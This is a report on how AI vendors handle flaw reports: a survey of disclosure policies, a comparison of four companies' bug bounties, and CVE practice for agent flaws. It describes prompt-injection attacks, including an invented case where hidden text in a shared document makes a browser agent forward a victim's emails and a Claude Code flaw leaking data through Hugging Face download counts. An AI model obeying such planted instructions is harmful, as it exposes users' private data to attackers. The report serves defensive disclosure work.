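Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no reporting channel, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure programme without payment, and 8% offered only a contact address. Most of the vendors without a channel were not among the best-known companies. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms, which may be harder for an outsider to attack.

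The 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws (18%) also had more complete policies in other respects. Of these vendors, 65% committed to response times, compared with 31% of the others, and 67% offered a safe harbour, compared with 18%. A company with an experienced security team is probably more likely to do all of these things, so the difference doesn't show that writing rules for AI makes a vendor more responsive. The other vendors also include the 21 that published little more than an address. Excluding them would raise the others' figures to at most about 38% for response times and 22% for safe harbour, which still leaves a large gap.

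### Which flaws are in scope

The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded certain flaws. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts because its text gives slightly different figures for harmful output and hallucination.

| Flaw named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
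| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These counts are so small that if one vendor changed its rules on prompt injection, the share accepting it would move by seven percentage points. At least 34 of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws did not name prompt injection.

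Vendors accept prompt injection more often than jailbreaking, probably because injection can harm someone other than the attacker. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. That reason doesn't apply when a stranger's web page hijacks the user's agent. But the survey counts direct and indirect injection together, so some of the four exclusions of prompt injection may cover only what users type themselves.

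The same attack could fit several rows of the table. If a planted message makes an agent send out private files, a researcher could report a prompt injection, unauthorised access to data, or harmful output. Policies were most favourable to reports when they described a flaw by the security rule it broke, so the researcher would do well to lead with what the attacker gained. The wrong label can lead a vendor to close a report, as happened when Anthropic mistakenly closed Johann Rehberger's as a model safety issue.

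Piao and colleagues discuss whether AI flaws need separate rules. One view is that a leak should be treated the same whether it came from an SQL injection or a prompt injection. The other is that AI flaws are different because fixing them may require retraining a model instead of correcting code. It seems that vendors should accept reports of AI flaws as they do other reports, but can't make the same promises about what they will do afterwards.

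### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

The researchers divided the vendors into three profiles.

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These vendors tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage reports, and most explain which flaws qualify. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.
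- **Silent (115 vendors).** These vendors accept security reports, but their policies do not mention AI. Some use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, where the submission form offers AI categories, but that doesn't tell a researcher whether the vendor will accept the report.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven of these vendors explicitly refuse reports about AI. The other 96 have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw.

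"Restrictive" is therefore a misleading name for a group in which most companies have no policy. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 whose policies mention AI, not 48. The difference is too small to affect the overall results.

A vendor's profile is a poor guide to how it will treat a particular report. Cursor was in the silent group, although it had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. It later fixed the misleading approval prompts that Wiz reported, while Anthropic, one of the nine most encouraging vendors, rejected Wiz's report. The survey measured only what vendors wrote, but one pair of responses doesn't show that policies are useless.

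### Reasons for excluding AI flaws

Eight vendors excluded flaws without a demonstrable effect on security. This rule is reasonable for filtering out reports of a chatbot saying something odd, and a researcher who demonstrates a complete theft can satisfy it. It works less well for a missing safeguard that would matter only after a successful injection. OpenAI declined the University of Washington's browser findings because they did not include a complete attack.

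Seven vendors excluded behaviour they considered normal for the product. Skyscanner, for instance, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". That is fair for an occasional wrong answer, since every language model gives them, but much less convincing for a hijacked agent that emails the user's documents to the author of a web page it read.

Five vendors, including Meta, excluded flaws that they could not reproduce consistently. This rule would exclude many working injections because, unlike ordinary bugs, they usually succeed only intermittently. An injection that works one time in five has about a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. A vendor could instead ask for a success rate over a stated number of attempts.

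Four vendors excluded flaws they considered low-risk. GitHub, for example, accepted some risk as the price of a more usable product.

Two vendors excluded flaws that they could not patch. OpenAI argued that model safety issues "cannot be fixed directly". This is largely true of a model's tendency to follow planted text, but vendors can often close the route by which data leaves. Google made a similar point in the phrase that Piao and colleagues took as their title, but used it to justify a separate reporting channel for abuse risks, not to refuse reports about them.

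### What vendors offer to pay

Only 33 bounty programmes accepted AI flaws and published what they paid for them. Of these, 20 used the same severity levels and rewards as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary one. Adobe, which has a separate "AI bonus tier", offers up to $15,000 for critical flaws in its AI features.

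Equal price lists don't guarantee equal payments, since the vendor still decides how severe each flaw is. The survey did not cover actual payments.

### What later surveys add

The survey's data end in August 2025, and some are already out of date. In March 2026, for instance, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that do not qualify as security flaws. Many of the 264 vendors don't sell agents, and the survey gives a small analytics company the same weight as Microsoft.

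*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, including browser agents, chat assistants and business platforms. It records a bounty or disclosure programme for 18 of them (60%). The comparable figure in the Edinburgh survey is about 56%, so makers of agents do not seem much better prepared for reports than AI vendors in general. The index also lists known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the agents, including Comet, Claude Code and ChatGPT. The other 22 are not necessarily safer, since researchers may have tested them less.

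*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added questions on whether each of the 13 model developers it assessed runs a public bounty that covers its model, explains how to report flaws, and discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. Earlier editions came out in 2023 and 2024, so future ones may show whether these practices spread, at least among prominent developers.

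*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and most had no question specifically about the model's version or the product through which the researcher had used it. This omission is serious for agents, because an attack that fails against a model in one product can succeed against the same model in another. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center included a question about whether the researcher had already published the flaw or was about to. A vendor needs to know this to decide how urgently to act.

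### Proposals for reporting flaws across companies

Some of the same researchers had proposed remedies a year earlier. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, security, law and policy. The paper's proposals cover both security flaws and safety problems such as harmful advice.

1. Researchers would use a standard report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, it would also state how often the problem occurs, which would help with injections that work only some of the time.
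2. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers unless there was evidence that they had broken the developer's rules for testing. They would also run "flaw bounties" with a broader scope than security. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) adds that the protection should also cover account bans.
3. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected company and, for sensitive flaws, decide how long to wait before publication.

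A center like this could have saved Wiz and LayerX from each writing to six companies about the same flaw. But it would have faced a difficult decision about when to publish. In Wiz's case, Augment still had no fix more than a month after Amazon released one. Publishing early would have exposed Augment's users to attack, while waiting would have left them unaware of a flaw that criminals might find on their own.

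Companies have begun to adopt parts of these proposals. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to offer (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne says it covers tests of unintended outputs and attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, which its older safe harbour for conventional software was not written to cover. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to sue, and to relax some of their terms of service. The safe harbour applies only to systems the customer owns or controls, but the customer promises to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

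Researchers can now fill out the standard report on FLARE-AI, an open-source website that Longpre and colleagues developed after consulting 49 experts. They must complete only six fields but can add more detail, and can then download the report or choose who receives it. The site does not store reports by default, which reduces the risk of attackers stealing a central collection of unfixed flaws.

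FLARE-AI also connects to VINCE, the system the CERT Coordination Center uses to handle software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review the reports they receive and arrange disclosure with affected companies where warranted, and they can issue CVE numbers. This would give much of the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center's work to an organisation that already has experience with it.

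It is too early to say whether any of this gets flaws fixed faster. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues leave measuring its effect on reporting and triage to future studies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the site was still a demonstration when it launched in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. A researcher who found the same flaw in six companies' products would probably still have had to send most of the reports separately.

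## How four bug-bounty programmes would treat one report

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all run bug bounties that could cover a hijacked browser agent. The same report could plausibly earn $15,000 from Google and nothing from OpenAI, because the companies disagree about what kind of flaw prompt injection is, how reliably the attack must work and how much a report is worth.

### An invented report

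Suppose a researcher creates two test accounts, one for an attacker and one for a victim. The researcher hides instructions in a document and shares it from the attacker's account with the victim's. The victim, who is signed in to webmail, asks a browser agent to summarise the document. The agent follows the hidden instructions and forwards the victim's ten latest emails to the attacker without asking for confirmation. The researcher runs the test 100 times in fresh sessions, and the emails arrive in 30 of them.

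Suppose also that the attack works equally well on OpenAI's browser, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge. This assumption shows what difference the programmes' rules make, but it is unrealistic, since Copilot would not type into a page when the University of Washington tested it in early 2026. The outcomes below are predictions, because the companies keep wide discretion over what they accept.

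### Security and safety channels

OpenAI has a security bounty for conventional vulnerabilities and, since March 2026, a separate safety bounty. The safety bounty covers third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration in products that include OpenAI's browser and ChatGPT Agent. Staff from both programmes triage the reports and can move a report from one programme to the other. The invented attack might also count as a security flaw, because OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the confidentiality of data, and stealing email does compromise it. But OpenAI may not consider a model following a planted sentence to be a technical flaw.

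Anthropic's public bounty, under a policy dated 7 May 2026, covers vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code. It excludes "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email instead. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so a researcher has to guess whether Anthropic would treat a hijacked agent as a flaw in the product or a bad response from the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from February 2025, adds to the uncertainty because it excludes "adversarial testing of our models", which arguably includes planting text to see whether Claude obeys it.

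Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000, but only for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get detailed information about biological threats out of the model across a wide range of questions. A hijacked browser agent would not qualify. Participants also have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. If a reviewer classifies the attack as a safety issue, the researcher can submit it to a paid programme at OpenAI but can only email it to Anthropic. Anthropic at first closed Johann Rehberger's report on stolen files as a safety issue.

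Google's AI bug-bounty programme, launched in October 2025, probably excludes prompt injections that only change what the model writes, and rewards those that steal data or take a harmful action. This would explain an apparent contradiction in its rules. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, but Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two among Google's own examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

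According to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), Google keeps complaints about content out of the bounty because the feedback button inside each product records the model version and context, which the safety teams need for retraining. Google also merged its reward tables for security and abuse, so researchers no longer have to choose between them.

Microsoft has the clearest rule, because it classifies an injection by what the attacker gains. If an injection lets the attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions as that user, Microsoft rates it "critical" when the victim doesn't have to do anything and "important" when the victim has to click at least once. Harmful or offensive output goes through a separate process without severity ratings.

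### Proof, payment and permission to publish

The table compares the programmes most likely to receive the invented report.

| Programme | Proof required | Top payment | Promised reply | Condition on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety bounty | A harmful action or leak, reproducible at least 50% of the time | $7,500 | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, public bounty | A working demonstration with steps to reproduce it | No maximum in the policy; $100 if only documentation changes | Acknowledgement in three business days | Written confirmation from Anthropic |
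| Google, AI programme | A clear threat within scope, verified by the researcher | $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers | None in the announcement | Reasonable notice and time to fix |
| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Security impact, reproducible on the latest version | $30,000 overall; $8,000 for prompt injection | None on the programme page | Microsoft's coordinated disclosure policy |

OpenAI's $7,500 maximum for safety reports comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which adds that a report must be severe, consistently reproducible and accompanied by clear recommendations for a fix to earn that amount. OpenAI's security bounty pays far more, and the gap probably widened in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn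 a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The article describes changes to the security bounty only, so the limit for safety reports is presumably unchanged.

Google pays most for reports of "rogue actions", which are attacks that change a victim's account or data. It pays up to $20,000 for these in flagship products such as Search, Gmail and the Gemini app, compared with $15,000 for reports of sensitive data theft. A multiplier for good reports can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

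Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, when the flaw is rated critical, and up to $4,000 when it is rated important. A poor report of a flaw rated important earns only $1,250. The $30,000 that Microsoft advertises is for other flaws, such as code injection.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat new products in opposite ways. OpenAI now plans short campaigns that pay researchers extra to test newly launched features. Anthropic treats flaws in a preview or beta as outside its core products for the first month after release, which presumably lowers the reward. That month can matter a lot, as PromptArmor showed by stealing files through Claude Cowork two days after its preview appeared.

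Of the four, only Anthropic states a deadline for replying, and it covers only an acknowledgement. The company promises "best efforts" to complete its investigation promptly but gives no date for a decision or a fix. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* warned that abuse reports might take longer than a week because reviewers had to work out how a real attack would unfold.

Anthropic also has the strictest condition on publication. It supports researchers' right to publish, but tells them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing. The policy sets no date after which they may publish anyway. Anthropic's safe harbour covers research that follows the policy, and the company alone decides whether it did, so someone who publishes after the customary 90 days without an answer may lose that protection. It is also unclear whether the condition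 still applies once Anthropic has rejected a report, since the company has little reason to keep a report secret if it says there is no vulnerability.

Google pays only if researchers give it reasonable notice and time for a fix, but it does not try to control what they publish afterwards. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google writes "we buy bugs, not silence" and offers to comment on researchers' drafts. Researchers and Google may disagree about what is reasonable, but Google cannot prevent publication by failing to reply.

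The researcher should be safe sending reports to all four companies at once, because Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere. Publishing is harder. An article about the attack on Gemini would also show criminals how to attack Claude, so the slowest company could delay all the publications.

### Where the report would end up

**Google** would probably accept the report, because the attack closely resembles Google's example of an injection that emails a victim's messages to an attacker. The AI programme pays up to $15,000 for data theft from its top two groups of products. The researcher could argue for the $20,000 rate, since the agent also sent mail from the victim's account, but forwarding a message changes little in the account.

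An attack on the browser may qualify for a separate reward. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to agentic browsers. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) reports that Google offered up to $20,000 for demonstrations against Chrome's agent, including theft of sensitive data "without an effective opportunity for user approval". According to SecurityWeek, Google later cut other Chrome payments, some to a tenth of their former amount, so the reward for attacks on the agent may also have changed.

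Neither Google's announcement nor these news reports mention a minimum success rate. A 30% success rate could still reduce the payment if the reward panel considers how likely the attack is to work.

**Microsoft** would probably accept the report too, but pay less. The victim had to ask for a summary, and if Microsoft counts that as interaction, it would rate the flaw important rather than critical and pay at most $4,000. The researcher could reply that asking for summaries is ordinary use of the product and that the victim never clicked on anything suspicious. If Microsoft agreed, the maximum would rise to $8,000. If Microsoft instead classed the flaw as information disclosure, the maximum would be $6,000 for an important flaw and $12,000 for a critical one. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is to exploit, so a low success rate could count against the report, although the rules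 do not specify a rate.

Two of Microsoft's exclusions could still apply to the report. One covers types of vulnerability for which the company is already investigating broad mitigations. If Microsoft is working on prompt injection in general, it could apply this exclusion to almost any report of it. The other covers vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models, which Microsoft tells researchers to report to OpenAI. If Microsoft blamed one of those models for following the hidden passage, it could send the researcher to OpenAI, whose own bounty requires a 50% success rate.

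The type of account also matters. The Copilot bounty covers tests with personal accounts. Microsoft ran a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot on work and school accounts from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. EchoLeak was an attack on this product, and a stolen work mailbox could be worth more to a criminal than a personal one. A researcher who finds such a flaw now could receive an award only under Microsoft's standard policy, which can cover reports outside a particular bounty.

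**Anthropic's** response is the hardest to predict. It eventually accepted Rehberger's similar report, which suggests this one should be in scope. A title such as "Unauthorised access to a user's mail" would be safer than "Claude follows hidden instructions", which reviewers might read as a problem with the model's responses.

Anthropic has no minimum success rate but requires enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Because this attack succeeds 30% of the time, a reviewer who tried it three times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time (0.7³ ≈ 34%). The researcher should therefore state the rate prominently and include records of all 100 runs.

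Even an accepted report might earn little. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and only to the first person who reports it. The policy leaves open whether the cause here is the missing confirmation or the model's general tendency to obey planted text. If the cause is that general tendency, Anthropic could treat nearly every new injection as a duplicate. And if Anthropic responded only by adding a warning to its documentation, the researcher would get about $100, the amount it paid for Comment and Control.

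**OpenAI** would probably refuse to pay under its safety bounty because the attack works too seldom, even though the bounty describes it almost exactly. OpenAI sometimes rewards other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, but only if they fall outside its listed categories, which include third-party injection.

The researcher might do better by reporting the missing confirmation separately from the prompt injection. The model obeyed the hidden passage in only 30% of runs, but whenever it did, the browser sent the emails without asking. If OpenAI designed the browser to always ask before sending mail, the missing confirmation is a conventional bug. The researcher could demonstrate it every time by asking the agent to send a message and showing that no confirmation appears. The report might then belong in the security bounty, which could pay well above $7,500 if OpenAI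 considered the bug critical. If the browser was never supposed to ask, this approach would fail.

### Facts that would change the result

A success rate of 55% would remove OpenAI's main reason for refusing the report. It would make less difference to the other programmes, though Anthropic's reviewers would find the attack easier to reproduce.

A confirmation prompt could matter more. If the user had approved the forwarding, Google might argue that the user could have stopped it. The researcher could point to the word "effective" if the prompt asked only whether to "continue" and did not show the recipient. Anthropic might make the same argument as Google, since it rejected Wiz's report on misleading approval prompts partly because the user had approved the edit. Its bounty policy already makes users responsible for some consequences of letting Claude Code edit files automatically.

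The report would be much weaker if the hidden text had only changed the summary. A false summary could harm someone who relied on it, for example by recommending a dishonest supplier. But Microsoft's classification lists no severity for an injection that only influences output, and Google and Anthropic would probably treat the false summary as a content issue. OpenAI might consider the report if the researcher could show plausible and material harm.

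All four companies would want proof that the attack can harm someone other than the attacker, and the researcher's two test accounts provide that proof. Anthropic forbids attacks on other people's accounts and says researchers must not "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain" data they collect. Read literally, the rule would forbid a test that steals the researcher's own dummy emails, though Anthropic presumably means other people's data.

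### The case for a reproducibility threshold

A threshold protects reviewers' time, because the number of attempts needed to see an attack succeed rises quickly as its success rate falls. The table shows how many independent attempts a reviewer would need for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. It also shows how often an attack would pass a simple version of OpenAI's test, which requires at least five successes in ten attempts.

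| True success rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 95% |
| 50% | 5 | 62% |
| 30% | 9 | 15% |
| 10% | 29 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 299 | Under 0.1% |

Companies have reason to worry about their reviewers' workload. Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). A person can write a plausible account of a prompt injection in minutes, and a single success may be only a one-off mistake by the model. Requiring the attack to work repeatedly filters out many such reports before an engineer investigates them.

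Random behaviour also makes repairs hard to check. Suppose a vendor's change cuts the success rate of the invented attack from 30% to 3%. If an engineer then tries the attack nine times, there is about a 76% chance that every attempt will fail, and the engineer may conclude that the attack no longer works. An attack that succeeds more often gives the vendor a clearer baseline for measuring a fix.

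A published number is also fairer than a vague demand for consistency, because the researcher knows what to aim for and can improve the attack until it qualifies, much as Zenity's researchers refined their calendar invitation. An attack that nobody can make reliable may also be less of a threat.

### The case against it

A 50% threshold is flawed because attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 51% after two attempts and about 83% after five (1 − 0.7⁵). OpenAI's announcement does not define an attempt, so a researcher could share two documents, count them as one attack and claim to meet the threshold. The attempts may not be independent, since a user whose agent ignores the first document may have settings that protect against the second. Even so, the result should not depend on whether the attacker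 sends one document or two.

The threshold also doesn't account for how many people the attack could reach. If 1,000 employees each ask an agent to summarise the same shared document, an attack that works 30% of the time would expose about 300 mailboxes. An attack that works 90% of the time but requires detailed knowledge of one victim would meet OpenAI's requirement while threatening far fewer people.

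Small tests can also produce the wrong result near the cutoff. An attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% fails the ten-run test 38% of the time, while the invented attack passes it 15% of the time. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 60%, so a researcher who had run only ten tests could blame bad luck for missing the threshold. This researcher could not, because 30 successes in 100 runs narrow the range to about 22% to 40%.

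A fixed threshold becomes harder to meet as models improve. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time when a researcher finds it, and a routine model update lowers this to 40% before anyone reviews the report. The flaw is still dangerous, but the report no longer qualifies. Better training could therefore reduce the number of accepted reports faster than it reduces the danger to users.

The argument about reviewers' time is strong for an attack that works once in 100 attempts. It is much weaker for one that works 30% of the time, because nine attempts would usually be enough to reproduce it, and software can make those attempts. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. Vendors could also have researchers do most of the work by requiring records of a set number of runs, including the failures. A researcher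 could falsify the records, but a few runs by the vendor would expose a wildly exaggerated success rate.

A graded scale would make more sense than a strict cutoff. Google's older abuse rules based payment on both impact and probability. A high-impact attack earned up to $13,337 if its probability was high, $3,133.70 to $5,000 if medium, and $1,337 if low. Google's assessment of probability was broader than a success rate because it covered the conditions an attacker had to meet and whether the victim was likely to notice. A vendor could add success rate to such a scale and pay less for unreliable attacks while still accepting reports of them.

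Meta and other companies have less precise versions of OpenAI's rule. OpenAI tells researchers how reliable an attack must be, but a vendor with no stated threshold may accept attacks that OpenAI would refuse.

### Tests of harm

All four companies also require researchers to show a harmful effect, though they word this differently. This requirement is easier to defend than requiring a 50% success rate. If instructions planted on a web page make a model print a rude word, the injection has worked, but the user has lost nothing and an engineer has little to fix. Requiring a demonstrated theft or unauthorised action lets reviewers concentrate on attacks that hurt people.

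The requirement works badly when a researcher finds a missing safeguard rather than a complete attack, as in the University of Washington's report on Atlas. To meet it, the researcher must also get past the model's defences, which takes longer and produces a more dangerous set of instructions. Meanwhile, the vendor loses the chance to add the safeguard before someone else completes the attack.

Google's reward for Chrome's agent partly avoids this problem. Besides theft and unauthorised actions, it covers injections that bypass a mitigation that should have stopped them. A researcher could earn a reward for showing that a defence had failed, even without stealing any email. The researcher would still need to demonstrate an injection, so a flaw like the one in Atlas might not qualify until someone found an injection that worked.

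Another drawback of some safety bounties is that they require secrecy. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that OpenAI's bounty for biological risks, like Anthropic's for universal jailbreaks, requires a non-disclosure agreement and admits people only by application or invitation. Secrecy makes sense when a report contains instructions for making a weapon. It would suit reports of hijacked agents poorly, because users need to know about the flaw before they can respond by disconnecting their email or turning the agent off.

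## CVE records, report backlogs and legal duties

Vendors can pay a researcher a bounty without telling users that their agent had a flaw. A CVE record can inform users because it gives the flaw a public number and lists the affected products. Agent flaws get these records inconsistently, partly because vendors usually get to decide first whether to assign one. The people who assign the numbers also have far more work than they did a year ago. Since September 2026, European law has required vendors to report some flaws they could once have kept private.

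### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, give the first opportunity to assign a CVE number to the issuer whose scope best fits the flaw, usually the product's vendor. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to have another issuer assign a number.

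Getting a CVE record is harder while a flaw is still private, because the researcher has to go through a dispute procedure if the vendor decides that no vulnerability exists. The rules may therefore give researchers with rejected reports another reason to publish early.

A flaw can get a CVE number even if the vendor rejects the report. The hostile blog post *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, from flyingpenguin, lists three flaws in Claude Code that have CVE numbers, although Anthropic had closed the reports on two of them as informational.

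Under the CVE rules, issuers must not refuse a number solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. They should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, especially when the resulting behaviour would surprise users, which supports Johann Rehberger's argument about Claude's default network access. But they should not normally count a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. An injection that only fools a classifier would therefore probably not qualify, though a flaw that then lets the data out might. When an issuer can't reach a clear decision, the rules favour assigning a number.

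OpenAI issues CVEs for its own products. Anthropic's role is less clear. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE issuer on 28 July for software and services it develops, maintains or distributes. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) instead describes a temporary status that lets Anthropic and OpenAI assign CVEs to flaws their models find in certain software. That matches the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial in which AI companies may not assign a CVE to a flaw if the product's supplier is an issuer. Anthropic may hold both roles, as OpenAI seems to. If so, it now gets to decide first whether a flaw in its own agents receives a CVE.

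Under the August rules, an issuer loses its right to decide first unless it offers a way to request a CVE that doesn't restrict publication of the record. Anthropic's bounty policy forbids researchers from revealing a flaw without written confirmation, so the bounty program would probably not meet this requirement if it were the only way to request a CVE from the company.

### Flaws on the vendor's servers

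OpenAI generally issues CVEs for flaws in software it distributes, but not for flaws on its servers. Its policy also excludes misconfigurations, extra layers of defence and model behaviour such as jailbreaks. It covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security work. AgentForger, the attack that used a link to build a malicious ChatGPT agent, would not normally have received a CVE under this policy.

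The usual reason for leaving out hosted flaws is that a CVE helps people find and update vulnerable copies of a program, and when a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, users have nothing to update. The CVE Program used to make this distinction in its *CVE Counting Rules*, which had issuers check whether a flaw existed only in an online service.

The current CVE rules recommend a public record if a flaw could cause significant harm, even when users don't have to do anything. Issuers mark such records with an "exclusively-hosted-service" tag. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud adopted this practice for critical flaws, and Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw also has a CVE. OpenAI's policy is hard to reconcile with the rule against refusing a CVE just because a product is hosted, though the word "generally" allows exceptions.

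Users may still need to act after a vendor has fixed its servers. A stolen access key keeps working until someone replaces it, and a company that doesn't know when its agent was vulnerable can't tell which logs to check. This is a good argument for vendors to publish flaws in hosted services that could have exposed data, even if nobody has to install an update.

### Two agent flaws with CVEs

In June 2026, flaws in two coding agents received CVE records a day apart.

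| | Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316 | Gemini CLI, CVE-2026-12537 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | GitHub | Google Cloud |
| Record published | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Affected versions | From 0.2.54 until the fix in 2.1.163 | Before 0.39.1 |
| Severity in the record, CVSS 4.0 | 6.0, medium | 10.0, critical |
| Severity elsewhere, CVSS 3 | 9.1, critical | 7.8, high |

The official Claude Code record describes a data leak that starts with a prompt injection. Claude Code could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user. An attacker who planted text in Claude's context could make it request files from the attacker's own pages there. Hugging Face counts downloads, so Claude could leak private data through its choice of files, without putting the data in a web address or sending a message. The attacker could then work out the data from the download counts.

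The Gemini CLI flaw was more conventional and did not require the model to obey planted text, according to the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). An attacker could put a malicious settings file in a software project. When Gemini CLI ran on that project in an automated workflow, the file could make it execute the attacker's commands before the sandbox started. CISA recorded no known exploitation of either flaw when the records appeared.

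Both flaws were in software with numbered versions, and engineers could fix them by changing ordinary code, but this doesn't fully explain why they received CVEs. Anthropic issued no CVE for Comment and Control, which it had scored at 9.4, and Manifold's forged click in the Chrome extension had none as of 14 July. The argument about hosted services doesn't apply in either case, because users run their own copies of both tools.

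The severity scores are also a poor guide to which flaw is worse. In the official records, Gemini CLI's flaw is rated much more severe. But Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* gives the Claude Code flaw 9.1 under an older version of CVSS, while *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the Gemini flaw 7.8. A security team that patches the highest score first could therefore start with either flaw, depending on which CVSS version it uses.

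Researchers also cannot easily count agent hijackings by searching CVE records. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses has a category for prompt injection, but neither record uses it. According to the catalogue's guidance, reproduced by CIRCL, a Luxembourg security centre, the root cause of an indirect injection may belong in a different category. GitHub classified the Claude Code flaw by its overly broad list of approved addresses, the exposure of data and the hidden channel. That is reasonable for engineers, but anyone searching by the prompt injection category will miss the flaw.

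### What users of old versions lose

Companies often keep a tool at one version so that updates don't disrupt their work. They rely on scanners to check the installed version against lists of known flaws. For the Claude Code flaw, Snyk's *Covert Storage Channel* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, lists the vulnerable versions and recommends upgrading. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* also carries the warning. Without a notice, a team has little reason to think an old version is dangerous, especially if the vendor describes the fix as a routine improvement.

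Gemini CLI shows the delay this can cause. Google published an advisory on 24 April 2026 with a severity of 10.0 and the fixed versions, but VPN Central's *Google fixes critical Gemini CLI flaw that could execute commands* found no CVE in it. The CVE record appeared 61 days later. Five days after that, the UAE government's Cyber Security Council identified the flaw by its CVE number in an alert, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google Gemini CLI* (2026). The council may have had other reasons for the timing. Some scanners also use GitHub's advisories, but anyone who relied on CVE records alone would have missed the flaw for two months.

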